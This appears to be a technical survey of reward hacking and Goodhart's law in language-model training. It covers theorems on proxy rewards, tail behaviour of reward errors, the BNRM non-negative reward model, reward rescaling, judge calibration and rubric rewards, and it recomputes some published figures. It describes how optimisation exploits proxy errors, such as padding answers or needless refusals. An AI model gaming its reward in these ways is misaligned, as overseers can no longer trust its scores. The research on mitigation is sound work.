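In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a proxy reward that includes only some of the attributes people care about. True quality rises strictly with every attribute, and the proxy rises strictly with each attribute it includes. A resource constraint prevents all attributes from rising together, and each attribute has a minimum value. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could still raise the proxy by lowering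 an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase an included one.

A small example shows the effect on quality. Let an answer's correctness s₁ and readability s₂ compete for limited space, so that s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0, where zero is an ordinary level of each. Let true quality be

−exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂)

which rises with both attributes at a diminishing rate. An answer with s₁ = −1 and s₂ = 1 has a quality of −3.1. Rewarding correctness alone first improves it, to −2 when both attributes are 0, which is the best possible quality. Further optimisation then trades readability away. At s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1 quality is back to −3.1, and at s₁ = 3 and s₂ = −3 it is −20.1.

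The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which this decline has no limit. For every level of quality, the feasible states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set, and the minimum value of some omitted attribute must be low enough. Optimising any continuous, strictly increasing proxy then eventually pushes quality below any given level. When the first condition holds, it is usually because each further gain in an attribute adds less to quality or uses more resources. If quality in the example were s₁ + s₂, trading readability for correctness would not lower quality, and the theorem would not apply.

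The theorem assumes monotonicity, so switching to another strictly increasing aggregator does not avoid its conclusion. A cap can avoid it, because the proof requires that increasing a measured attribute always raises the reward. In the example, if the reward stops rising at s₁ = 0, the best answer is among those with the highest reward, but so are answers that are just as correct and barely readable. The theorem also does not apply when the attributes need not trade off against each other, for instance when clearer reasoning makes an answer both more correct and more readable. It describes the limit of optimisation, so it does not predict how much optimisation is safe.

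The paper's two remedies do not depend on the shape of the aggregator. The first is to make the AI system keep the omitted attributes at their original values. If the proxy equals true quality at those values, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in quality. The second is to keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rank attributes by how much quality a unit of resource adds when used on each. Rewarding the highest-ranked attributes guarantees some improvement, provided the system wastes no resources and the designer changes the reward before the ranking changes. In the example, a designer would reward correctness up to s₁ = 0 and then stop. The second remedy requires the designer to know which attributes matter most at each stage, including those that no feature measures.

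### Unhackable proxies

One could instead look for a proxy whose score never rises when true quality falls. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if, for some two ways of behaving, one scores strictly higher on the proxy and the other strictly higher on the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

A proxy with non-negative weights can still be hackable. In one of their examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Both proxies are monotone, since cleaning an additional room never lowers the score. Rewarding all three rooms equally is unhackable when their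 true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when they are 1, 1.5 and 3, since the proxy then scores the two less valuable rooms above the kitchen even though they are worth less in total.

The definition is much harder to satisfy when behaviour is random, as it is for language models, which sample their answers. Suppose good, middling and bad answers have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and the reward model assigns them rewards of 1.5, 1 and 0, so it ranks them correctly. A language model that gives good answers 60% of the time and bad ones otherwise has an average quality of 1.2 and an average reward of 0.9. One that always gives middling answers has a quality of 1 and a reward of 1. Moving from the first language model to the second therefore raises the average reward but lowers the average quality.

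Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all random behaviours, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and those that rank every behaviour exactly as the true reward does. When a model simply picks an answer, the second condition requires the proxy to be an increasing linear function of true quality, so any nonlinear rescaling is hackable, even if it is monotone. Considering only nearly deterministic or nearly optimal behaviours doesn't help. For any finite set of behaviours that are not all equivalent, there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy other than the true reward, but finding one requires knowing the true reward.

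Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. In the example with three answers, fully optimising the reward still leads to the good answer every time. A hackable proxy need not be gamed in practice, and Skalse and colleagues suggest measuring how likely training is to encounter the harmful pairs. Still, the theorem shows that a reward's shape cannot replace limits on optimisation.

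### When to stop optimising

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied these limits in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees. They optimised proxies at varying distances from the true reward, and in 19.3% of their experiments the true reward rose and then fell.

Their explanation is geometric. They describe a behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state. Average reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation starts in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the one that raises the true reward fastest, both rewards increase. When the path meets a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction can lower the true reward. In the padding example, the budget of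 ten units is such a face.

If the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, this leads to a stopping rule. Training should stop once

(gain in the proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (the fastest possible rate of gain)

At θ = 30°, this means stopping once the proxy rises at less than half its fastest rate. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents any decline in the true reward, and it did so in all their experiments. It also stopped many runs too early, and the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% depending on the environment.

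Monotonicity does little to limit θ. When a model picks from a fixed list of answers, the cosine of θ is the correlation between the two rewards across the list. If every combination of feature values is equally common, two monotone functions of the features never have a negative correlation, so θ is at most 90°. But at θ = 90° the rule stops training as soon as the path turns. θ can exceed 90° when raising one feature means lowering another. Among the ways of spending the ten units of effort, m and true quality have a correlation of −1, so θ is 180°.

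### How the tail of the error matters

Several other theorems concern how a proxy's errors are distributed. The proxy's score is S = V + E, where V is true quality and E is the error. The error has a heavy tail if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The tail is heavy for a power law, for example, and light for a normal distribution.

Suppose first that true quality V and error E are independent. KL-penalised training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(S/τ), which equals exp(V/τ) × exp(E/τ) because the proxy score S is V + E. The average of exp(E/τ) is the same at every level of quality, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. True quality therefore has the same distribution as if the language model had been trained on V alone, and its average keeps rising as the penalty weakens. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa,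 Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states a theorem to this effect for light-tailed quality and error. The argument requires exp(V/τ) and exp(E/τ) to have finite averages, which excludes even exponential tails when τ is small.

A KL penalty can fail to prevent over-optimisation when the scores under the original model are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in this case, some model has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. Their construction makes very high-scoring answers slightly more common. For example, suppose a score exceeds t with probability t^(−3) under the original model, and the new model raises that probability to t^(−0.8). At t = 1,000, the average score rises by 6 with a KL divergence of 0.057. At t = 1,000,000, it rises by 24 with a divergence of only 0.0005. Because so few answers change, average true quality stays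 close to its original value if true quality is light-tailed. The theorem shows that such models exist but doesn't establish whether training finds one.

Selecting the top-scoring answers gives similar results. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses quality that is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with independent errors. If the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1, average quality rises to 0.9 as selection narrows to the top 10% of scores, and stricter selection doesn't change it.

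Power-law errors cause harm. If the error exceeds x with probability (0.05/x)^2.5 for every x above 0.05, the correlation between score and quality is 0.97.

| Answers kept | Lowest score kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All | – | 0.50 |
| Top 6% | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Top 1 in 4,000 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Top 2 in a million | 10 | 0.52 |

Strict selection favours the answers with the largest errors and loses nearly all the improvement, although average quality never falls below its starting point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a smaller share of answers than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be harmful, where ρ is the correlation between score and true quality. That threshold would be 26% here, but average quality peaks when about 6% of answers are kept, so the rule gives only a rough order of magnitude. If true quality also has a power-law tail, and that tail is heavier than the error's, the score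 becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter.

### Errors that depend on quality

Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, light tails no longer protect true quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the score is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with mean zero and variance 4. The highest scores then come from these noisy answers, so quality cannot grow without limit. The paper gives the limiting quality as 0, but it is 1, because the better noisy answers still reach a high score more easily. If the noisy answers were instead those with V between −3 and −2, extreme selection would lower average quality from 0 to −2, even though the score would be right on average at every level of quality. The same thing happens when scores are more spread out for wrong answers than for right ones, as in the first section.

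The damage can also be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but a heavier tail for worse outputs. Selecting on the score then drives average quality towards minus infinity.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two more dependent cases. In the first, V and E are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b. Among answers that score above a high threshold t, average quality is approximately

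[(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)] · t

With a = 4 and b = 1, each extra point on the threshold adds 0.8 points of quality if c = 0, 0.71 if c = 1, and 1 if c = −1. They call this case benign because quality keeps growing, even though the correlation between score and quality among the selected answers shrinks to zero. They conclude that dependence does not change the outcome when both tails are light. This conclusion is too general, because the example from Kwa and colleagues also has light tails and its quality stops at 1. The benign result comes from joint normality, which makes average quality a linear function of the score.

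In the second case, quality is exponential with mean 1, and worse answers tend to have larger errors. For x above 1, the error exceeds x with probability x^(−k). When t is large, answers that score above t have an average quality of about t^(−k). At t = 30, that is 1/900 for k = 2 and 1/27,000 for k = 3. Average quality is lower with the lighter tail (k = 3) because an error of a given size then indicates a worse answer.

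Dependence between a reward model's errors and true quality may explain over-optimisation in language models better than heavy-tailed errors do. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found an approximately normal distribution. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They could not search every possible text. But if the errors in such reward models are light-tailed, the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause, and Kwa and colleagues attribute them to this dependence.

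### What bounds and caps change

A monotone aggregator can have errors of any of these kinds. A weighted sum of features has a heavy tail if any feature with a positive weight has one, as a citation count might. Rescaling the proxy with a strictly increasing function does not affect best-of-n or the results about keeping a top share of answers, but it can affect KL-penalised training. For example, taking the logarithm of a feature with a power-law tail gives it an exponential tail.

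Bounding the score prevents a model from gaining a high reward with almost no KL divergence. If every score lies between 0 and B, the average score can rise by at most B√(KL/2). In the earlier example, where the divergence was 0.0005, unbounded scores allowed a rise of 24, but with B = 10 the limit is 0.16. The bound must apply to each answer's score, not just the average. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding only the average makes matters worse, because once the average is near its ceiling, the easiest way to improve the objective is to return to the original model.

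A cap does more, because it limits how selective optimisation can be. If the score stops rising at c, even unlimited training leaves the language model drawing from all answers that score at least c, in their original proportions. In the power-law example, a cap at 1.03 would hold average quality at 0.94 however hard one trained, whereas a cap at 2 would let it fall to 0.64. The benefit depends on placing the cap near the peak. Kwa and colleagues add that clipping can introduce errors when true value is heavy-tailed. For instance, a stock-trading system with clipped profits would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

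*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a fixed limit on optimisation. But the theorems show that someone who knows the distribution of the errors can calculate the turning point, and someone who knows a bound on the angle between the two rewards can stop before any decline. The paper is right that neither a monotonicity constraint nor any other property of the score alone provides that knowledge.

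### Features that are good in moderation

A feature may also improve an answer only up to a point. Let z be an answer's length in hundreds of words and let true quality be 6z − z². Quality peaks at 9 at 300 words and falls to 0 at 600. The 600-word answer still counts as dominating the 300-word one, and every strictly increasing reward of length gives it a higher score. The dominance guarantee does not apply here because true quality does not always rise with length. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also exclude such attributes by assuming that quality keeps rising as any attribute increases.

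Splitting length into two features can restore the monotonicity premise. One feature measures length up to 300 words, and the other is minus the number of words beyond 300. True quality rises with both, so a monotone aggregator can represent it exactly. But the designer has to know the length at which quality starts to fall, which differs between a request for a date and a request for a proof.

A feature's correct sign can also depend on which other features the aggregator includes. In the padding example, quality rises with m among writers who all pad by the same proportion. Once q is also a feature, quality equals (3q − m)/2, which falls as m rises with q fixed, because a higher m for the same real work can only mean more padding. A designer who sets each feature's sign from its overall correlation with quality would require the reward to rise with m, and the best aggregator under that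 constraint would give m no weight.

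## Experiments with non-negative reward models and rescaled scores

Instead of choosing proxy features and their signs, a designer can let the reward model learn its own features and require only that each one count in an answer's favour. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Zhibin Duan, Guowei Rong and colleagues build such a model, called BNRM, and report that it reduces over-optimisation. Other researchers leave the reward model unchanged and apply an increasing function to its score.

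### How BNRM works

In the last layer of an ordinary reward model, both the features and the weights can be negative. BNRM replaces this layer with

r(x) = θ₁(x)Φ₁ + … + θ_K(x)Φ_K

where K is 1,024. Each factor θ is a non-negative number that the network computes for the answer x, and each Φ is a non-negative weight shared by all answers. The network is the feature extractor, and the weighted sum is a monotone aggregator.

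The Bayesian part concerns uncertainty. For each factor, the network outputs a probability distribution over positive numbers instead of a single value, and each weight has a distribution too. Training draws samples from these distributions, turns them into scores, and maximises

average log-probability of people's choices − η · (KL divergence from the priors)

where the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and η is 10⁻⁵. The priors are gamma distributions, which Duan and colleagues chose to encourage sparsity. In a sparse model, only a few factors are active for any one answer, and many of the shared weights are close to zero.

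BNRM was trained on 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset, starting from Google's Gemma 2B language model. On held-out comparisons it picked the preferred answer 74.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary reward model. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, BNRM scored 72.5% and the ordinary model 64.5%. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the network's internal representation, came close, with 71.6% on the held-out comparisons and 71.2% on RewardBench. BNRM's advantage over the ordinary model was larger when data were scarce. With 1,000 comparisons, it did as well on RewardBench as the ordinary model did with 20,000.

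### Over-optimisation and length

To measure over-optimisation, Duan and colleagues ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts, with n up to 405, and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model for the gold score. As n grew, the scores from all the reward models they tested rose. They report that on the newer Gemma-2-2B model, responses selected with the ordinary reward model showed severe over-optimisation, while those selected with BNRM continued to get good gold scores.

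This is the most direct evidence in favour of BNRM, but it has two limits. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 samples, so BNRM's curve could still peak beyond the range tested here. Judging by its name, the gold model was also trained on Unified-Feedback, the source of BNRM's training data. If both models learned the same bias from those data, exploiting it would raise both scores.

In the hard subset of the RM-Bench benchmark, the worse answer in each pair is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between length and score on this subset was 0.488 for the ordinary reward model and 0.123 for BNRM. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) targets length bias directly with DIR, a method that penalises information in the network's internal representation about which answer is longer. DIR lowered the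 correlation on RM-Bench only from 0.533 to 0.468, though with a different language model and training data. The paper's ordinary reward model favoured long answers even though the preferred answers in its training data were shorter on average.

A low correlation does not make a reward model accurate, since random scores would have a correlation of zero. On the hard subset, the ordinary reward model scored the better answer higher in 33.6% of pairs. BNRM improved on this by only 2.7 percentage points, so it still scored the worse answer higher in nearly two thirds of pairs. Over the whole benchmark, accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.4%, and about nine tenths of that gain came from safety questions.

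### Language models trained with BNRM

Duan and colleagues also used BNRM to train two language models by reinforcement learning on 20,000 prompts. They report that average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 62.83% to 74.98% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 55.68% to 62.25% for OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT.

The starting averages in the BNRM paper are wrong. The eight individual results average 67.51% and 62.08%, so the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 percentage points, not 12.2 and 6.6. The error probably comes from the paper by Li, Cheng and colleagues, whose averages over nine benchmarks are identical to those the BNRM paper gives for eight. Their paper has almost the same results for the other methods but includes a ninth benchmark, ProcessBench, on which every model scores poorly.

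The table shows the averages printed in the BNRM paper and the averages recomputed from the eight benchmarks. It also includes DIR, which the BNRM paper leaves out of this comparison. PoE, ALBM and DIR are reward models designed to ignore length.

| Reward used in training | Llama-3.1, printed | Llama-3.1, recomputed | OpenRLHF, printed | OpenRLHF, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.83 | 67.51 | 55.68 | 62.08 |
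| Skywork reward model | 63.31 | 67.54 | 56.94 | 62.76 |
| PoE | 63.14 | 67.47 | 57.85 | 63.87 |
| Length penalty | 61.36 | 65.91 | 56.54 | 62.63 |
| ALBM | 63.92 | 68.65 | 57.72 | 63.58 |
| InfoRM | 62.80 | 67.36 | 55.34 | 61.98 |
| DIR | – | 71.01 | – | 64.93 |
| BNRM | 74.98 | 74.98 | 62.25 | 62.25 |

On the OpenRLHF model, BNRM does worse than four of the five alternatives in its own paper, and DIR does better than all of them. On Llama-3.1, BNRM has the highest average, but two benchmarks account for 94% of its gain over the starting model. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0% on TriviaQA and from 66.5% to 83.3% on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. The other six benchmarks improved by 0.6 points on average. Training on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to have taught the model so many facts, so the jump on TriviaQA may reflect a change in how it formats its answers.

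Duan and colleagues also compared the trained Llama-3.1 with the starting model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer 50% of the time and the starting model's 22% of the time, and called the rest ties. Two human experts judged 50 pairs of answers. One preferred the trained model 26 times and the starting model 21 times, a split that could easily occur by chance if the models were equally good. The other preferred the trained model 25 times and the starting model 10 times, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. These comparisons suggest that training with BNRM improved the model, but they do not show that BNRM was better than an ordinary reward model, because no model trained with an ordinary reward model was included.

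### What non-negativity contributes

BNRM differs from an ordinary reward model in having non-negative factors and weights, priors that favour sparsity, random sampling, and an extra network layer. Duan and colleagues also trained it at five times the learning rate of the ordinary models, and at ten times in their largest experiment. They did not test an otherwise identical version that allowed negative weights, so their results cannot show how much non-negativity helps.

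They did vary η, which sets how strongly training pulls the distributions towards the priors. Reducing it to a tenth of its usual value gave the lowest overall accuracy of any setting they tried, but accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7%, slightly above the main result. A strong pull towards the priors therefore does not seem to explain the gain on RewardBench. The learning rate might explain part of it. BNRM reached 71.75% accuracy on held-out comparisons after a quarter of a pass through the data, which the other models had trouble reaching after one and a half passes.

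There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that non-negativity does much. When a reward model learns its own factors, it can get around the constraint by learning their complements. Suppose that a factor p measures the share of an answer that is padding, from 0 to 1, and that an ordinary reward model gives it a weight of −3. A non-negative model cannot use that weight, but it can learn the factor 1 − p and give it a weight of 3:

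3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p

The two scores differ only by the constant 3, which doesn't affect comparisons between answers or optimisation. Replacing θ with B − θ works in the same way for any factor θ with an upper bound B.

A single factor can even reproduce an entire reward model. If a reward model r never scores an answer below −c, the first factor can be r + c with a weight of 1, and every other factor can have a weight of 0. The first factor and all the weights are then non-negative, and the new model ranks every pair of answers as r does, including the answers that r overrates. BNRM's network can represent this solution, at least approximately, because it computes its factors with a linear layer followed by a ReLU, which leaves non-negative numbers unchanged. Non-negativity therefore does not rule out any reward function whose scores have a lower bound, although it may still influence which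 solution training finds, and the priors discourage a solution like this one.

Duan and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage. They constrain only the final layer, so the network can still learn non-monotone relationships between an answer's content and its score.

A positive weight does not guarantee that a learned factor is a good feature. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 describe some of the factors with the highest weights, and it described one, with a weight of 0.0302, as a sign of misplaced refusals and low-quality replies. The answer with the highest value of this factor, 0.97, was a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. The factor adds about 0.03 points to that refusal's score. The aggregator could give the factor a weight of zero, but it could not use the factor to lower the score. To penalise such replies, the network would have to learn a factor that is low for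 them and high for other answers.

The paper offers two theoretical arguments for its factors, and neither is convincing. The first is that non-negativity and sparsity make the factors unique, apart from their order and scale. But if two answers score 6 and 4, the same factor could produce both scores, or a different factor could produce each, and either way each answer would have just one active factor. The second is a bound on how much accuracy can drop on new kinds of data, which becomes infinite when the incoherence of the weights is zero. Incoherence usually measures how far the entries for a group of active factors are from being linearly dependent. In BNRM each entry is a single number, and any two numbers are linearly dependent, so the incoherence is zero whenever two or more factors are active.

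### Rescaling and best-of-n

Rescaling a finished score means applying an increasing function h to r(x). As the first section noted, this has no effect on best-of-n if h is strictly increasing. Let a be the highest-scoring of n answers and b any other. Then r(a) ≥ r(b), so h(r(a)) ≥ h(r(b)), with equality only if r(a) = r(b). The same answer therefore still has the highest score, and any ties are unchanged. Rescaling leaves the curve of gold score against n unchanged, so it cannot move the peak.

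The proof requires the same function h for every answer to a prompt. If h also depends on an answer's length, for example, the order of the answers can change. The proof also doesn't cover functions with flat stretches, such as most isotonic fits, because they create new ties.

These ties can help. Suppose a reward model gives scores from 1 to 5 equally often, and the answers with these scores have true qualities of 1, 3, 4, 2 and 0. With many samples, best-of-n picks an answer with a score of 5 and a quality of 0. Isotonic regression of quality on the score, as in the second section, gives 1, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25 and 2.25. The four highest scores are now tied, and breaking ties at random gives an average quality of 2.25. The plateau works like a cap, although it begins before the peak and includes some bad answers. It also depends on having rated answers from beyond the peak, since otherwise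 the data would not show the decline.

### Rescaling in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, even a strictly increasing rescaling matters, because the KL-penalised solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r(x)/τ).

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a rescaling from this formula. They call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Their goal is a language model that multiplies each answer's original probability by P(good)^(1/τ). This matches the KL-penalised solution if the rescaled score is

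u(x) = log P(good) = log σ(r(x) − r_ref)

where r_ref is the reference answer's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a lead in score into a probability of winning under the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With τ = 1, training on the original score raises the second answer's probability ten times as much as the first's. With the rescaled score, the ratio is 1.01. If the reference is already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and a learned reward model probably cannot measure it reliably.

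Below the reference, the rescaled score rises almost one for one with the original, and above it the curve flattens towards a ceiling of zero. The curve has diminishing returns throughout, so as a function of the original score, the rescaled score satisfies the k = 2 condition from the second section. Comparisons determine each prompt's scores only up to an arbitrary additive constant. Without r_ref, that constant would affect whether the prompt's answers fell on the steep or the flat part of the curve.

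When a designer adds several scores together, rescaling them first can change even the best-of-n choice. Suppose that separate reward models score helpfulness and harmlessness. Answer A has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each, while answer B has a 45% chance on helpfulness and a 99% chance on harmlessness. The original scores, measured from the reference, are log odds, and they add up to log 81 for both answers, so they tie. The rescaled scores are log-probabilities, and they add up to log 0.81 for A and log 0.4455 for B, so A wins. Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the rescaled total reflects the chance that an answer beats the reference on both, provided that the two judgements of a given answer are independent. Both totals rise with each of the original scores, so monotonicity allows either one, even though they trade off helpfulness and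 harmlessness differently.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The reference was a typical refusal for harmlessness and the 85th percentile of sampled answers for helpfulness. They trained the model with several strengths of KL penalty and measured how often its answers were both more helpful and more harmless than the starting model's. The rescaled rewards did better at every level of KL divergence. With the original scores, the improvement shrank at high divergences, which is the usual sign of over-optimisation. However, one of the judges was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it could miss errors it shared with the smaller ones.

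### The same ranking with very different results

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, by Jiayi Fu and colleagues, compares more ways of rescaling. Their own method uses σ(r − r_ref) without the logarithm, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma2-2B for one pass through a dataset of prompts and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 compare its answers with those of the starting model. The win rates in the table include a correction for length.

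| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no further training | 50.0% | 899 |
| Original score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardised by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation either side of the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid, as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Scaled to 0–1 by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
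| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

At any point in training, these rescalings keep the original score's order for any two answers to the same prompt, except that clipping creates ties. The differences in win rate, from 0% to 71%, therefore come mainly from how much reward each rescaling gives for a given improvement.

Scaling by the minimum and maximum did almost as well as the sigmoid, even though it is linear at any given moment and has no plateau, so these results do not show that a plateau explains the benefit. Dividing the reward by its range has the same effect on the objective as multiplying the KL penalty by that range, and Fu and colleagues also found that a tenfold increase in the KL penalty lowered the reward and raised the win rate. Part of the benefit of rescaling may therefore come from weaker optimisation. The table cannot separate this effect from that of a plateau, because it compares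 models after equal amounts of training rather than at equal KL divergence.

A fixed ceiling on the original score reduced over-optimisation, but clipping around the mean did not. This may be because the mean rises as the language model gets higher scores, which raises the ceiling too. Fu and colleagues also tried σ(3(z − 3)), where z is the lead over the reference. Like the sigmoid, this function lies between 0 and 1, but training on it still led to over-optimisation. At three points above the reference, its slope is 0.75, compared with 0.045 for σ(z), so it rewards further gains about 17 times as strongly in a region where the score is less reliable.

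The log-sigmoid did worse here than in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Its reference is the 85th percentile of the reference scores instead of the score of an ordinary answer, so its curve flattens later than the sigmoid's.

Some of the failures may also be due more to unstable training than to gaming. The algorithm in these experiments trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. In later tests on several language models, the sigmoid helped less with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that has no critic. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that a more stable critic is an important part of the benefit.

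### Calibrating AI judges

Isotonic regression is also used in evaluation, to estimate a language model's average quality rather than to choose between answers. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap AI judge, to score answers to 4,961 prompts. The answers came from five configurations, each a combination of a language model and its instructions. GPT-5 provided more expensive reference scores between 0 and 1. Landesberg and Narayan used answers from one configuration to fit a rising curve from the cheap scores to the reference scores, then applied it to all five.

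Calibration reduced the typical error in a configuration's average score from 0.083 to 0.022. The share of correctly ordered pairs of configurations rose much less, from 90.9% to 91.8%. The calibration used a rising curve, which cannot reverse the order of individual answers, although it can change the order of averages. When Landesberg and Narayan also let the calibration depend on answer length, which can reorder individual answers, the share rose to 94.4%.

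The calibrated scores for a configuration instructed to give confusing, low-quality answers were 0.31 too high on average, although they still ranked it last. (The paper gives 0.48 as the corrected value, but that appears to be the calibrated score before correction. Otherwise the calibrated score would have been 0.79, higher than the roughly 0.75 of the other configurations.) The curve was fitted to the judge's scores for answers from a model that was trying to help, and the same scores meant something different for deliberately bad answers. The curve is also flat below the lowest score in its data, so terrible answers may have received the same calibrated score as merely weak ones.

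A language model trained against a reward can cause the same problem, because its answers differ from those used for calibration. A change in the proportion of good answers can also make the estimates wrong. In a separate experiment on pairwise preferences, one side won about half of the test comparisons. When that side won only 30% of the calibration comparisons, the estimates were too low by 0.14. Optimisation is meant to increase the proportion of good answers, so a curve fitted before training may be wrong afterwards even if the judge has not changed.

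Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 reference scores for each new configuration and testing whether the calibrated scores are right on average. Their test correctly flagged the unhelpful configuration. A developer could run it at intervals during training, but a test of the average can miss errors that cancel out or a few badly overrated answers. Their experiments use calibration only for evaluation, so they do not show what happens when a language model trains on the calibrated score.

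Isotonic regression can also predict overconfident probabilities. Suppose each comparison has a label of 1 if the side with the higher score was right and 0 otherwise. The fitted probability at the highest score is then exactly 1 whenever the last label is 1, by the formula for the top of the range in the fourth section. If a judge's scores are concentrated near the top, many new comparisons may get this prediction, and some of them will be wrong. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, which is infinite when a prediction made with certainty is wrong. Capping probabilities at 0.999 reduces this penalty to 6.9.

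In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) tested isotonic regression among several ways of calibrating the combined votes of AI judges and reward models, but used beta calibration for the main results. Beta calibration fits a three-parameter curve and pulls it towards leaving the probabilities unchanged, so a single label has less influence on the top of the range than it does with isotonic regression.

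Li also derives the best weights for combining votes when judges make independent errors. A judge that is right with probability p should get a weight of log[p/(1 − p)], which is 0.85 for a judge that is right 70% of the time and −0.85 for one that is right 30% of the time. The second judge is just as informative as the first, because reversing its vote gives the right answer 70% of the time. A monotone aggregator cannot reverse the vote, so it must give this judge zero weight and lose the information.

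### The missing test with named features

No published study appears to have made a language model's reward model monotonic in named proxy features, such as correctness or the number of citations, and then measured over-optimisation. Duan and colleagues measured the gold score under optimisation, but their factors have no predefined meaning. The rescaling experiments constrain how the reward depends on a finished score, but not how it depends on individual features.

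The length penalty in the first table comes closer to a monotonicity constraint because it acts on a specific feature in a fixed direction. It subtracts 0.001 points for each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer. But the underlying reward model can still add more than that for extra length, so the total need not fall as answers get longer. Training with this penalty lowered Llama-3.1's recomputed average from 67.5% to 65.9% and raised the OpenRLHF model's from 62.1% to 62.6%. Fu and colleagues also tested ODIN, which trains one score that is correlated with length and another that is not, then uses only the second. The resulting model's answers were four times as long as the starting model's, and its win rate was 0%.

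A direct test would be to train two reward models on the same comparisons and features, with equally careful tuning, require non-negative weights in only one, and plot the gold score against n for both. People or a model trained on different data would provide the gold score. The feature extractor would have to stay fixed while the aggregators were trained. Otherwise the network could change what a feature called "correctness" measures, and the constraint on its weight would lose its meaning.

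## Experiments with rubric rewards, which are monotone by construction

Rubric rewards score an answer on named criteria and add up the results with non-negative weights, so the aggregator is monotone. No experiment compares them with an otherwise identical reward that is not monotone, but the existing experiments can still show how much over-optimisation remains when the aggregator has no dips or reversals to exploit.

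### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. For a question about a child's fever, it might give 5 points for saying when to seek emergency care, 3 points for naming the temperature that counts as a fever, and −4 points for recommending aspirin. An AI judge reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met. The judge is the feature extractor, its verdicts are the proxy features, and their weighted sum is the aggregator.

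The negative weight looks like a breach of monotonicity, but the designer can reverse that criterion. The feature becomes "does not recommend aspirin", with a weight of +4. If gᵢ is 1 when criterion i is met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = [Σ wᵢgᵢ (desirable criteria) + Σ |wᵢ|(1 − gᵢ) (undesirable criteria)] / Σ |wᵢ|

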